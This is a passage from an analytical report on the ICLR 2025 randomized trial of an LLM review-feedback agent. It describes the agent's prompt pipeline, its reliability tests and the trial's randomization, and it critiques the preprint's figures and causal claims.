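# The ICLR 2025 randomized trial of language-model feedback to peer reviewers

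## What problem was the ICLR 2025 experiment meant to address?

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is a leading annual conference in machine learning, a field where researchers publish much of their best work at conferences rather than in journals. In autumn 2024 its organizers ran a randomized trial on their own peer reviewers. They built the Review Feedback Agent, a system that used a large language model (software that generates text) to read newly submitted reviews. For about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews, picked at random, the system could send the reviewer private suggestions for improving the text, which the reviewer was free to ignore. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported the results in an April 2025 preprint, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* All trial figures from here on come from the preprint, not from the journal version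 that followed in 2026.

### How ICLR reviews a paper

ICLR 2025 received 11,603 submissions and assigned each one to about four volunteer reviewers from the research community. Every reviewer fills in the same form, which has four text sections (summary, strengths, weaknesses, and questions) and five numerical scores (soundness, presentation, contribution, overall rating, and the reviewer's confidence in their assessment). Reviewers submit the form on OpenReview, the website that hosts ICLR's submissions, and ICLR makes the reviews public there.

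Authors do not see the reviews until the review period closes. During the rebuttal period that follows, authors reply to each review, and reviewers can respond and change their scores. Authors can also revise the paper during this period, which ICLR's 2025 reviewer guide describes as unusual among machine-learning conferences. An area chair, a more senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, reads the reviews and the discussion and recommends acceptance or rejection. If a paper is borderline, the area chair can call a meeting with the reviewers before making a recommendation.

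According to the guide, area chairs rely on reviews to make decisions, and authors use them to improve their work whether or not ICLR accepts it. A review can serve one of these purposes without serving the other. For example, a two-line review with a well-judged score is somewhat useful to an area chair but almost useless to an author.

### Why the organizers thought reviews needed help

The organizers were responding to rapid growth in submissions. In *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback*, the blog post that announced the trial, Zou (2024) reported that submissions rose 47% in 2024 and a further 61% in 2025, which is about a 2.4-fold increase over two years. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, with 3,422 submissions in 2022 and 11,672 in 2025, though its 2025 count differs slightly from Zou's.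 Each additional paper needs about four more reviews, so a conference growing at that rate has to recruit new reviewers quickly or give existing ones more work. Zou claimed that this strain often leads to inconsistent reviews.

The preprint's most concrete figure on poor reviews comes from a different conference, the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which covers research on language processing. ACL let authors flag reviews for particular faults, and they flagged 12.9%. Thakkar and colleagues attribute this primarily to vague, surface-level criticism.

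The original breakdown, which Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues (2023) published in *Program Chairs’ Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023*, supports that reading only loosely:

| Fault flagged by authors at ACL 2023 | Share of all reviews |
|---|---|
| Stock objections ("not novel", "too simple", "not SOTA") | 5.38% |
| Reviewer shows no expertise | 4.3% |
| Scores do not match the text | 3.55% |
| Not specific enough | 2.16% |
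| Rude or unprofessional | 1.69% |
| Missing or too short | 1.63% |

("SOTA" means state of the art; the objection is that a method does not beat the best published result.) Authors could flag one review for several faults, so the shares overlap. Together, stock objections and lack of specificity would account for about two-fifths of the flagged reviews if the two overlapped completely, and a little under three-fifths if no review carried both flags. A stock objection can also be specific. A reviewer can name the exact benchmark on which a paper falls short and still apply a bad standard, since ICLR's guide tells reviewers that missing the state of the art is not by itself grounds for rejection.

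Flags also come from authors, who have a stake in the outcome. ACL (2023), summarizing the same report, noted that authors complain most about reviews with low scores. Rogers and colleagues took the area chairs' comments to suggest that many of the flags were not fully justified. They found the 12.9% figure reassuring because online discussion had made the problem sound much worse.

Thakkar and colleagues also cite an older survey of 11,800 researchers across the sciences, in which 98% considered peer review essential but only 55.4% were satisfied with the reviews they received. They give no comparable figures for ICLR, and no measurement showing that its reviews got worse as submissions rose. The growth in submissions is well documented, but the decline in review quality, though plausible and widely reported, is much less well measured.

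A better-supported reason to try feedback on individual reviews was that reviewers hardly ever get any. Chen and colleagues point out that reviewers receive little formal training, and that exchanges on OpenReview are usually about the paper rather than the quality of the review. Some reviewers are also unlikely to use training materials. In ACL's exit survey, 13.4% of the reviewers who responded said they would probably never spend time on reviewer training in any format. Reading a suggestion about a review they have just written takes less effort than training.

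### What a vague comment looks like

The organizers' instructions for the agent include an example of a vague review comment: "The paper's novelty is limited considering the ICLR standards." An author can do little with this comment except restate the contribution, because the reviewer hasn't said which earlier work the paper resembles, which part of the contribution is too small, or what the standards are.

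The same instructions include a comment on another paper that makes the same kind of complaint properly. The reviewer doubts the method's novelty because it goes only one step beyond the techniques Task Arithmetic and TIES-Merging, by adding trainable weights, and notes that only page 6 covers the new part. The authors can answer these specific points by arguing that the added weights matter more than the reviewer thinks, running a comparison against the two techniques, or conceding the point and expanding page 6.

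For this trial, a comment's specificity is how precisely the reviewer states what is wrong, where, why it matters and what would resolve it. The comment about page 6 is precise about what is wrong and where, but leaves the authors to work out what would satisfy the reviewer. Under the organizers' instructions, it is still detailed enough to need no suggestion. The organizers were targeting comments that clearly fail, and they repeatedly warned against nitpicking.

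### What the organizers targeted

They settled on three kinds of comment, after reading reviewer guidelines from several AI conferences, published lists of lazy reviewing habits, and reviews from earlier ICLRs:

- Vague or unjustified criticisms, where the agent would ask the reviewer to be more specific.
- Questions or objections that the paper already answers, where the agent would point to the relevant passage. In one example from the instructions, a reviewer complains that the efficiency experiments in Figure 4 leave out Transformer models (the type of neural network behind most language models), when Figure 5 reports exactly those results.
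- Unprofessional remarks, such as telling authors that they are "clearly not fit to be in research", where the agent would ask for a rewording.

Thakkar and colleagues say they aimed to improve reviews in general and, in particular, to reduce the number that are vague and carry little information. The agent was supposed to work only on points the reviewer had already made, not to add new criticisms of the paper.

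### Who ran the trial, and on what terms

Four researchers at Stanford University (Nitya Thakkar, Mert Yuksekgonul, Jake Silberg and James Zou) built the agent, deployed it, analysed the data and wrote the preprint. Zou also helped run ICLR 2025 as an associate program chair. The conference's five program chairs, Carl Vondrick, Rose Yu, Nanyun (Violet) Peng, Fei Sha and Animesh Garg, advised on the study and are co-authors. An ethics board reviewed the study and classed it as low risk.

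The people who evaluated the agent had therefore also built it or approved its use. Random selection protects the simple comparisons from much wishful thinking, but it protects judgements less, such as whether a revised review is better. Evidence from outside the team is therefore useful, and some comes from the study by Chen and colleagues, who surveyed and interviewed ICLR reviewers from University College London.

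The use of language models in peer review was already contentious. Thakkar and colleagues cite an estimate that 10.6% of reviewers at ICLR 2024 had used one to help write their reviews. ICLR allowed this if reviewers took responsibility for the text. According to Chen and colleagues, the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition banned language models from every part of review writing in 2025, including translation.

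Much of Zou's announcement described limits on the agent. It would not write or edit reviews, and reviewers could ignore its suggestions. Only the reviewer and the program chairs would see the suggestions. They would play no part in acceptance decisions, which human reviewers and chairs would still make. Reviewers would get the suggestions early enough to revise their reviews before authors saw them, and would have no further exchange with the agent.

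Zou also promised a voluntary, anonymous survey of authors, reviewers and area chairs after decisions were released, to help assess the pilot. The preprint describes the same privacy rules in operation but reports no results from that survey. This omission matters because the suggestions were ultimately meant to help authors, and a survey would have been the most direct way to ask them whether their reviews were useful.

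### From announcement to results

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 October 2024 | Zou announces the trial on ICLR's blog |
| 14 October | The review period opens |
| 15 October | The agent starts sending suggestions |
| 4 November | Reviews are due |
| 12 November | The review period ends and the rebuttal period begins |
| 4 December | The rebuttal period ends |
| 15 April 2025 | ICLR's blog carries a summary of the results; the preprint appears the same month |

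The dates for reviewing and rebuttal come from the preprint. In its reviewer guide, ICLR had planned for reviews by 3 November and discussion with authors from 13 to 26 November, but warned that the schedule might change.

A search up to October 2026 found no later use of the agent at ICLR or elsewhere, although its code is public. ICLR's retrospective on its 2026 cycle does not mention it. The most similar tool is REVAS, a separate opt-in tool that checks draft reviews for specificity, among other things. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) describes REVAS.

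### Three meanings of a good review

"Review quality" can mean at least three things, and improving one may not improve the others. Specificity makes a review useful to authors. Claim accuracy is whether a criticism is true of the paper. Verdict reliability is how closely the scores reflect the paper's quality rather than which reviewers it happened to get.

A specific comment can still be wrong. The reviewer who complained about Figure 4 named the figure, said what was missing and called the omission a key limitation. That comment is fairly specific, but it is wrong because the results are in Figure 5. The reviewer who wrote only that the novelty was limited may have been right. Specific comments are easier to check, and authors can correct false ones in their rebuttal. But the extra detail is not evidence that a criticism is true, and an area chair may well find a mistaken objection more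 convincing if it includes a section number and two citations than if it is a single line. Conferences treat accuracy as a separate duty. ICLR (2025), in a statement about its 2026 cycle, said that reviewers must not make false or misleading claims, whether or not they use a language model.

Another problem is that two reviewers can list the same flaws, accurately and in detail, and still disagree about whether those flaws justify rejecting the paper. At ACL 2023, agreement among three reviewers' scores was about 0.3 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Thakkar and colleagues cite this kind of inconsistency as part of their motivation, pointing to an experiment at NeurIPS 2014 in which two committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. But they gave the agent no direct way to address it. They did not show it the reviewer's scores,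 and they instructed it to leave alone any comment that mentioned a score.

The organizers designed the trial around making reviews more specific. Zou announced that the aim was to make reviews more constructive and actionable for authors. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, the blog summary of the results, Zou and Thakkar wrote that the agent was meant to improve discussion between authors and reviewers, not to argue for or against any paper. The agent was to address the accuracy of a reviewer's comment only when the paper already answered it, and only if the agent was certain that the reviewer was wrong. It had no instructions to look for other errors, such as a misremembered earlier paper or a mistaken statistical objection that no passage in the submission addressed.

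## How did the system write its suggestions?

The Review Feedback Agent started about an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, which gave the reviewer time to fix typos first. It received the text of the paper and the four written sections of the review. A standard program extracted only the text from the paper's PDF, so the agent had no access to plots or diagrams. The team left out the reviewer's scores, so the agent could not detect a harsh review with a generous rating, one of the faults that authors flagged at ACL 2023.

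The output was a list of feedback items. Each item paired one comment from the review with a short suggestion for improving it.

### The pipeline, step by step

Before the trial, Zou described the agent as a pipeline of several language models. In practice it was one model called five times with four sets of instructions, because two of the calls did the same job. Thakkar and colleagues divided the work because a single call could not both write good feedback and format it correctly. The pipeline ran as follows:

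1. Two "actors" each read the paper and the review and draft a list of suggestions.
2. An "aggregator" merges the two lists. If both actors picked the same comment, it keeps the better suggestion. If only one did, it keeps the suggestion only if it seems essential.
3. A "critic" checks the merged list against the paper and corrects or deletes anything false. It also deletes nitpicks and items that only compliment the reviewer.
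4. A "formatter" turns what remains into comment-and-feedback pairs and removes any pair that contains no suggestion.
5. Four automated reliability tests check the finished list. If it passes all four, the agent posts it as a private reply to the review.
6. If the list fails any test, the agent starts again from step 1. If the second list also fails, the reviewer gets nothing.

The two actors have the same instructions. A language model's output is partly random, so two runs on one review can flag different comments, and the team wanted that variety. The aggregator and the critic receive the paper, the review and the actors' full instructions. The formatter receives only the list, so it cannot check anything against the paper.

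### The checklist

The actors are instructed to compare each comment in a review with a checklist of four faults, skipping summaries, praise of the paper and remarks about typos.

The first fault is asking for something the paper already contains. The actors were to respond only if they were certain the reviewer had made this mistake, to quote the relevant passage word for word, and to phrase the point as a polite question. In one example from the team's instructions, a reviewer complains that a paper on protein interactions ignores that most pairs of proteins don't interact. The sample feedback quotes a passage from section 3.3 that deals with this problem. The agent did not always follow the quotation rule, however. At least one item it posted during the trial only names a table, and another sample in the same instructions cites a theorem by number without quoting anything.

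The second fault is a vague or unjustified claim. The team gave four criteria for a comment that authors can act on:

- It identifies the section, paragraph, figure or table where the problem occurs.
- It states the problem explicitly.
- It explains why the problem matters.
- It gives at least one example of what is unclear or wrong, and at least one of what would resolve it.

The team told the actors that most comments are already specific and actionable and need no feedback, and gave several examples of comments to leave alone. In one, the reviewer names two existing systems and asks the authors to discuss the differences more carefully. The reviewer doesn't point to a place in the paper or explain why the differences matter, yet the team considered the comment good enough. The examples therefore set a much lower standard than the criteria. The standard for questions was lower still, since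 in most cases a question only had to be clear.

One of the examples of comments that should receive feedback is hard to defend. A reviewer disputes a paper's assumption that most graph neural networks (models that learn from networks of linked items) work better when linked items are alike. The reviewer names a dataset that breaks the pattern, gives models' accuracy on it, and lists other factors that matter. The sample feedback advises asking the authors for evidence "rather than simply disagreeing", although the reviewer had given reasons. An agent that followed this example closely would nudge reviewers to turn arguments into questions.

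The third fault is an unsupported claim that the paper lacks novelty. The agent was to ask the reviewer for the closest earlier papers and how they resemble and differ from the submission. A reviewer who called a method "not innovative enough" while admitting to no expertise in the field would get a suggestion to phrase the point as a question. But the team instructed the critic to delete any request for more detail if the reviewer doubted an algorithm's novelty because it seemed to combine two named techniques.

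The last fault is a personal attack or inappropriate remark, which the team interpreted broadly enough to include overconfidence about a method. One sample suggestion is to soften a reviewer's claim that a technique will "NEVER" work well in high dimensions.

The checklist has no item for objections that rest on a bad standard. The team had drawn on ACL Rolling Review's list of 16 common reviewing shortcuts, which language-processing researchers call "lazy thinking" when reviewers use them to dismiss papers, but did not instruct the agent to object to a shortcut if the reviewer applied it in specific terms. Such an instruction would have been reasonable to try, since *LazyReview* (2025) introduced a dataset of review passages labelled by type of shortcut and found that such labels helped people rewrite reviews better.

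### One comment from draft to posting

Thakkar and colleagues published some of the items that the agent posted, but not the earlier drafts. The table below paraphrases a real reviewer comment and the item the agent posted in response. The stages in between are invented to show what each one does.

| Stage | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Review | The reviewer asks for a more detailed description of the experimental setup and the tools used | Real |
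| First actor | Drafts: "Which parts of the setup are missing?" | Illustrative |
| Second actor | Drafts: "Good point. Do you want hardware details beyond those in Section 4.1, or training settings?" | Illustrative |
| Aggregator | Keeps the second draft, which gives the reviewer more to work with | Illustrative |
| Critic | Deletes the compliment, and also the mention of Section 4.1, which turns out to cover something else | Illustrative |
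| Formatter | Places the suggestion under the reviewer's original comment | Illustrative |
| Posted item | Asks which aspects are missing, and offers hardware, software versions, training settings and quantization (storing numbers at lower precision) as possibilities | Real |

The comment fails the checklist because the authors can't tell which details the reviewer wants. The posted item contains a question about which ones, along with four possible answers. These answers make replying easier, but they also weaken the team's rule that the agent should work only on points the reviewer had already made. A reviewer who had nothing particular in mind could paste in all four and so request specific details they had never thought were missing.

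### What the reliability tests check

The team wrote the reliability tests as further prompts to a language model. They check that the feedback:

- suggests a change and does not simply praise the reviewer;
- addresses the reviewer, not the paper's authors;
- adds something to what the reviewer already wrote;
- has the correct format.

The idea came from Ribeiro and Lundberg's *Testing Language Models (and Prompts) Like We Test Software* (2023). They start from the premise that most requests to a language model have many acceptable answers. There are many good ways to shorten an email, for example, but a developer can still check that the new version is shorter and keeps the important information. They argue that a model can often make such checks accurately, even on its own output, because judging one property of a finished text is easier than writing a text that has every desired property.

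This kind of test works well for form and usefulness. A person can tell whether a suggestion addresses the reviewer by reading it, and whether it adds anything by also reading the comment next to it. Checking whether a paper answers a reviewer's objection requires reading the paper and sometimes expert judgement. The team left that check to the critic, with instructions to confirm that every quotation appears verbatim in the paper and to verify every factual claim.

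None of the four reliability tests checks for hallucination, where a model makes things up, although Thakkar and colleagues credit the tests with reducing that risk. An invented claim about the paper would pass if it came with a new suggestion, correctly formatted and addressed to the reviewer. The critic was the real safeguard, but it was the same model that had written the drafts, so it may well have made the same mistakes. A few lines of ordinary code could have checked whether each quotation appeared in the paper, though not whether it answered the reviewer's point. The preprint does not mention any such check.

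The two kinds of error also have different consequences here than in software testing. Ribeiro and Lundberg prefer tests that rarely raise false alarms, even if they miss some faults, because developers need to trust a test when it fails. At ICLR, the agent only had to run again after a first false alarm, but a missed fault went straight to a reviewer. Stricter tests that caught more faults would therefore have made sense. Thakkar and colleagues give no error rates for the tests on live reviews, so their strictness is unknown. *Personal thoughts on a randomized study of LM-based review feedback agent*, a critical blog post by a researcher who had declined an invitation to review for ICLR 2025, also objects to the missing error rates.

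### How the team built and tuned the agent

To choose a model, the team gave the same prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared the feedback without knowing which model had written it. They chose the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They do not report how many people took part, how many reviews the comparison covered or how clearly Claude won.

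All three were commercial models, so using them meant sending submissions to an outside company. This was easier at ICLR than elsewhere because ICLR makes submissions public during the review period. *Personal thoughts* assumes that other organizers would need authors' agreement first, especially where papers are confidential, and says it is unclear whether ICLR's authors had agreed.

To tune the agent, the team collected 50 reviews from ICLR 2024 that they considered poor in at least one of the three target areas. They ran the agent on these reviews, read its feedback and adjusted the prompts until they were satisfied with the feedback on all 50. They also wrote up to five test cases for each of the four reliability tests and reworded the tests until they gave the correct result on every case. Finally, they ran the finished tests on the agent's feedback for the same 50 reviews and refined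 the agent until all of it passed.

The team tuned the prompts until all 50 reviews passed, so a 100% pass rate was guaranteed if they kept going long enough. It is therefore weak evidence of how well the system would handle reviews the team had not seen. The prompts may have become fitted to quirks of those 50 reviews, which is called overfitting. The usual precaution is to keep some reviews out of the tuning and use them for a final test, but Thakkar and colleagues do not describe doing this.

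Ribeiro and Lundberg's example shows how much a failure rate can depend on which cases are tested. When they tested a simple email assistant on shortening 60 emails, it lost important information in 8.3% of them. They then had a model write more emails resembling the failures, and the rate rose to 23.5%. The new emails were deliberately harder, but ICLR's live reviews also differed from the tuning set. The 50 tuning reviews were all poor, so testing on them could not show how often the agent would bother someone who had written a good review.

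Chen and colleagues reproduce a feedback email, sent to one of their participants, which suggests that the filters let nitpicks through. It has three items. The first is a fair request that the reviewer, who had doubted that the paper suited ICLR, say which aspects were out of place. The reviewer had also listed earlier studies that the authors failed to mention, and the second item is a request to say which aspects of those studies were most relevant. The reviewer's comment was already at least as specific as the one about two existing systems that the team had instructed the agent to leave alone. The third item begins by calling the reviewer's suggestion helpful, although the instructions forbid praise, and then proposes further questions for the authors. The reliability tests would not have stopped it, because they block feedback only when it is all praise. One email can't show how common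 such items were, but it does show that the feedback reviewers saw didn't always follow the rules in the prompts.

### What it cost and how much it produced

A run took about a minute and cost around 50 cents. Much of that cost probably came from the length of the papers, since four of the five calls included the full text. At that price, we calculate that one run for each of the 22,467 reviews randomly selected to receive feedback would cost about $11,200, excluding retries and development. Most reviews arrived two or three days before the deadline, and the team thanks Anthropic for raising the limit on how quickly they could send requests.

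| Outcome | Reviews | Share of the feedback group (our arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent posted feedback (the recipients) | 18,946 | 84.3% |
| The agent found nothing to suggest | 2,692 | 12.0% |
| The feedback failed the reliability tests twice | 829 | 3.7% |

The last row comes closest to a result on unseen reviews. It shows that the agent rarely failed its own tests, which is good, but lenient tests would produce the same figure. Thakkar and colleagues describe the 2,692 reviews in the middle row as well written. *Personal thoughts* points out that this seems to mean only that the model flagged nothing in them.

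The agent found something to suggest in most reviews. A single vague comment was enough to trigger feedback, so a review that received it could otherwise be excellent. The agent posted 69,836 items, or about 3.7 per recipient (our arithmetic). Most recipients got a handful, but one review received 17. The team limited each suggestion to one or two sentences, but the prompts set no limit on the number of items.

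### What the suggestions asked for

To summarize the items, Thakkar and colleagues twice had a language model sort 1,000 randomly chosen ones into five groups. A second model picked five non-overlapping groups from these ten, and a third assigned the items to them. The examples in this table are paraphrased from real comments and feedback in the preprint.

| What the agent wanted clarified or added | Reviewer's comment | Agent's suggestion |
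|---|---|---|
| Concerns about methods | The authors should describe the setup in more detail | Say which details are missing |
| Specific analyses, baselines or references | The experiments are toy examples, far from real engineering systems | Name real systems or benchmarks that would be more convincing |
| Comments on figures or format | Figure 2 is very hard to understand | Say which elements are confusing, or propose another format |
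| Limitations or wider implications | The method supports only binary labels | Ask what this means in practice and whether the method could handle more classes |
| Requests about theory or proofs | How standard are the assumptions behind two theorems? Other papers that use similar ones would help | Ask for other works with similar assumptions, or for a comparison with typical ones |

Nearly half of the suggestions fell into the first group, and the second group was the next largest. Reviewers took up suggestions from all five groups at similar rates.

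Some of the examples are much more useful than others. The suggestion about engineering systems would give authors a clear target. The one about Figure 2 is sensible but generic, because the agent had no access to the figure. The suggestion about the two theorems begins by calling the reviewer's question excellent, then mostly repeats it, since the reviewer had already asked for other papers with similar assumptions. One of the four reliability tests was meant to catch feedback that restates the comment, but this suggestion passed and became one of the preprint's five showcase examples.

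All five groups concern making comments clearer, more detailed or better justified. None covers misreadings of the paper or unprofessional remarks, the other two problems the team set out to address. Five broad groups can easily hide rare suggestions, so the agent may sometimes have addressed these problems, but Thakkar and colleagues confirm that it seldom commented on misreadings. They attribute this largely to the rule that the agent had to be certain of the error and quote the paper.

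## How was the trial randomized, and which comparisons are causal?

Before the review period opened, the team randomly split the submitted papers into three equal arms. In one arm, the team selected none of a paper's reviews for feedback. In another it selected a random half of them, and in the last it selected them all. Thakkar and colleagues do not report how many reviews each arm contained, but dividing the totals by three gives a reasonable estimate:

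| Arm | Papers | Reviews in the feedback group | Reviews in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,850 | 0 | 14,940 |
| Half | 3,850 | 7,470 | 7,470 |
| All | 3,850 | 14,940 | 0 |

We calculated these figures from 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers and rounded them. We assumed that papers in each arm had the same number of reviews on average.

Each review had a 50% chance of being in the feedback group, and the split was 22,467 to 22,364. Thakkar and colleagues mostly analyse the trial as if they had drawn reviews individually from a single pool. This doesn't affect the average difference between the groups, but it obscures that reviews of the same paper were usually in the same group, and that about a third of the control group reviewed papers on which other reviewers could get suggestions.

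### From selection to posting

Of the selected reviews, 3,521 received no feedback. The agent had no suggestions for 2,692 of them, and its feedback on the other 829 failed the reliability tests.

| Group | Reviews | Share of all reviews | Share of the feedback group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 22,364 | 49.9% | n/a |
| Feedback group | 22,467 | 50.1% | 100% |
| Recipients | 18,946 | 42.3% | 84.3% |
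| Selected, but no feedback posted | 3,521 | 7.9% | 15.7% |

The 42.3% and 7.9% come from the preprint, and we calculated the other percentages. Both of the preprint's figures are shares of all reviews, but Thakkar and colleagues sometimes present them as shares of the selected reviews. They write that less than 8% of selected reviews received no feedback, but the true share is about twice that. A figure caption gives 42.3% as the share of selected reviews that received feedback, but the true share is 84.3%. The underlying counts add up, so these are labelling errors and no reviews are missing.

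The abstract also gives the wrong number of reviews that received feedback. Its figure of "more than 20,000" fits the number selected, but feedback was posted on only 18,946, the number Zou and Thakkar give in their blog post. Other work has since repeated the confusion. Chen and colleagues describe a trial of more than 20,000 reviews in which 43% received suggestions, from which a reader would reasonably conclude that about 8,600 received them, less than half the real number.

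### Why the feedback group includes reviews that got no feedback

The feedback group in Thakkar and colleagues' main comparisons includes the 3,521 reviews that were selected for feedback but received none. This is an intention-to-treat analysis, which estimates the difference between the groups as randomized.

The feedback group includes reviews that the agent left alone, and removing them would make the comparison unfair. The agent decided which reviews to leave alone by reading them, so those reviews were probably clearer than average. The control group contains about as many equally clear reviews, but nobody knows which ones they are because the agent never ran on that group. Dropping the clear reviews from the feedback group only would mean comparing weaker reviews, which had more room for improvement, with a control group that still included clear ones.

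The team could have avoided this problem by running the agent on every review and then choosing at random which reviewers saw the result. It could then have compared reviews that received feedback with control reviews for which the agent had also written suggestions. This would have roughly doubled the cost of running the agent.

Intention to treat has a cost of its own, which is that it dilutes the effect. If selection made no difference to the 3,521 reviews without feedback, the average effect on recipients is the intention-to-treat effect divided by 0.843, or about 19% larger. A reader who relied on the preprint's 7.9% would add only about 9%. (Both corrections are our arithmetic.)

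The assumption behind this correction is probably close to true, but the agent's instructions raise one doubt. The formatter was instructed to write "Thanks for your hard work!" if it had nothing to suggest, and was told that its output would go straight to the reviewer. Thakkar and colleagues don't mention whether anyone received this message. It would probably have prompted few revisions, but it might have led some reviewers to reopen their reviews.

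### Which comparisons show cause and effect

The comparisons between groups in the preprint fall into three kinds:

| Groups compared | Outcomes | Causal? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback group and control group | Change in review length; length of rebuttals and of reviewers' replies; average score changes; acceptance | Yes |
| Recipients and control group | Share of reviews updated; share of reviewers who edited a score | Approximately |
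| Recipients who updated their review and recipients who did not | Change in review length; score changes; length of rebuttals and replies | No |

The comparisons between the feedback and control groups are the most reliable, because reviews were assigned to them at random. Conferences accept papers, not reviews, so for acceptance the team compared papers in the "none" arm with papers that had at least one selected review. This comparison is still randomized, but it combines papers on which half the reviewers could get suggestions with papers on which all of them could. Separate results for the three arms would have shown whether more feedback had a larger effect.

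A randomized comparison can mislead if it includes only some of the people randomized. Thakkar and colleagues report the average length of reviewers' replies to authors, but don't say whether they counted non-repliers as zero words. If they left non-repliers out, and the suggestions persuaded some reluctant reviewers to write a short reply, the average could fall even though engagement had risen. The average could also rise even though engagement had fallen, if the suggestions put off reviewers who would have written short replies.

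In the preprint's best-known result, reviewers updated 26.6% of reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of control reviews. This comparison of recipients with the control group leaves out the reviews that the agent classified as needing no feedback, so the two sides are not quite alike. That difference cannot explain the whole gap. Even if reviewers updated none of the 3,521 reviews in the feedback group that received no feedback, the group's overall update rate would still be more than twice the control rate (our arithmetic).

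The differences in the share of reviewers who edited a score are about one percentage point or less, so leaving out those reviews could matter more for these comparisons. It is unclear whether Thakkar and colleagues left them out, because they write of reviewers "who received feedback" but may have meant the whole feedback group.

### Why reviewers who updated are a poor comparison group

Reviewers who received suggestions chose whether to update their reviews, and those who did differed from the others before any suggestion arrived. Thakkar and colleagues found that reviewers who submitted early were more likely to update, and suggest that these reviewers were better organized and perhaps already more engaged. Zou and Thakkar note that early submitters in the control group also revised more, even without suggestions.

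An invented example shows how comparing reviewers who updated their reviews with those who didn't can mislead. Suppose that 1,000 reviewers receive suggestions, and that the suggestions have no effect on how they later reply to authors. Half are engaged reviewers who write 130-word replies, and 200 of them update their reviews. The other half write 100-word replies, and 50 of them update. The average reply is then 124 words from reviewers who updated and 112 from those who didn't. This 12-word gap arises entirely because engaged reviewers were more likely to update. In the preprint, the actual gap between these groups was 14 words.

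Updating may still have affected replies, but the gap can't be used to measure that effect. The gap in review length has a further problem, because the team counted a review as updated only if the reviewer made more than a trivial edit, so the other reviews could hardly have grown much.

Early submission does not bias the comparison between the feedback and control groups, because both should contain about the same share of early submitters. Comparing only the early submitters in the two groups would also be fair, because they submitted before they could receive any suggestions on that review.

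### The missing reminder arm

Reviewers in the control group received no message. Recipients of feedback got an email, and the example that Chen and colleagues reproduce was sent by ICLR's associate program chair with the subject line "Feedback on your review". Before reading any advice, recipients therefore had a reason to reopen the review and a sign that the organizers were paying attention to it. Thakkar and colleagues report that reviewers knew a language model had generated the feedback, but the example email doesn't mention one. Some reviewers may have given the suggestions more weight because they seemed to come from a chair.

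The trial can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the notification. That would have required another arm in which reviewers received an equally official email asking them only to reread their review and make vague comments more specific. If that email had worked nearly as well, organizers could have gotten most of the benefit at almost no cost, without sending papers to a commercial model.

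One reviewer told Chen and colleagues that the suggestions were "very general" but still useful for prompting him to "rethink my review". This is some evidence that a reminder alone would have helped, and for him it might have worked equally well.

However, the advice clearly shaped some revisions. Thakkar and colleagues describe a reviewer who had complained that a paper covered only classification and no other visual tasks. The agent offered two sample questions about object detection and segmentation, and the reviewer added both to the review word for word. A plain reminder would not have produced those sentences, but it might have led the reviewer to write something equally useful, and the trial provides no way to estimate how often that would have happened.

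### Spillover between reviews

A simple comparison of two groups assumes that suggestions on one review have no effect on other reviews. At ICLR, this assumption could fail in two obvious ways.

The team randomized papers and reviews, not people, so the two groups could be linked by a reviewer who had reviews in both. According to ICLR's *2025 Fact Sheet* (2025), 18,325 reviewers took part and reviewed 2.6 papers each on average. By our arithmetic, a reviewer with two papers had a 50% chance of having reviews in both groups, and a reviewer with three had a 75% chance.

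A reviewer who had learned from suggestions on one paper might write a better review of the next, even if that review was in the control group. This would make the effect of the suggestions look smaller than it was. A busy reviewer might also spend their time revising the review with suggestions and neglect the others, which would make the effect look larger. Reviewers had limited opportunity to learn, though, since most reviews arrived close to the deadline.

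Reviews of the same paper could also affect one another's rebuttals, because the same authors answer all of them, often with limited time. If they write more in reply to a detailed review and less in reply to the others, the difference in rebuttal length will overstate how much the suggestions added to the discussion as a whole.

The three-arm design is well suited to detecting this second kind of spillover. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu and Shaikh, 2026) describes designs of this type, which first assign groups to different levels of treatment and then randomize individuals within each group. One standard test, described in *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016), compares untreated individuals in treated groups with individuals in groups where nobody was treated. At ICLR, this test would compare about 7,470 control reviews in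 the "half" arm with about 14,940 reviews in the "none" arm. If authors wrote shorter rebuttals to the control reviews in the "half" arm than to those in the "none" arm, for example, suggestions to one reviewer probably drew the authors' effort away from another.

Thakkar and colleagues do not report this comparison or explain why they used three arms. Spillover through reviewers would have been harder to study because they did not access or store reviewers' identifiable information, so they would have needed anonymous codes to link each person's reviews.

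*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). There, by contrast, each reviewer followed one policy for all of their reviews, either a ban on language models or limited use. This made the trial less representative, because the team could randomize only reviewers who would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed limited use. Only 1,920 of more than 17,000 reviewers qualified.

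### Language models in the control group

Reviewers in the control group could also use language models, since ICLR allowed it. Six of the nine reviewers whom Chen and colleagues interviewed had already used AI tools in peer review, and a control reviewer could have asked a chatbot to find vague comments before submitting.

A ban on language models would not have reliably kept the control group free of AI. Kim and colleagues report that 22.5% of surveyed ICML reviewers under a ban admitted to using a language model anyway. That figure may not apply to ICLR, because reviewers had much better models in 2026 than in autumn 2024.

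Randomization should have spread reviewers' private use of language models evenly between the groups, so that use doesn't bias the comparison. The comparison measures the effect of adding official suggestions to whatever help reviewers were already using. That effect is probably smaller than it would be among reviewers who had no such help, but it's arguably more useful for a conference to know.

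Reviewers could also have learned about the trial in advance. Zou announced it five days before reviewing began and gave an example of each type of comment that the agent would flag. Reviewers in either group who read the announcement and took more care as a result would have written better first drafts. The trial can't detect that improvement because it has no group of reviewers who were unaware that feedback might come.

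### Reviews of the same paper are related

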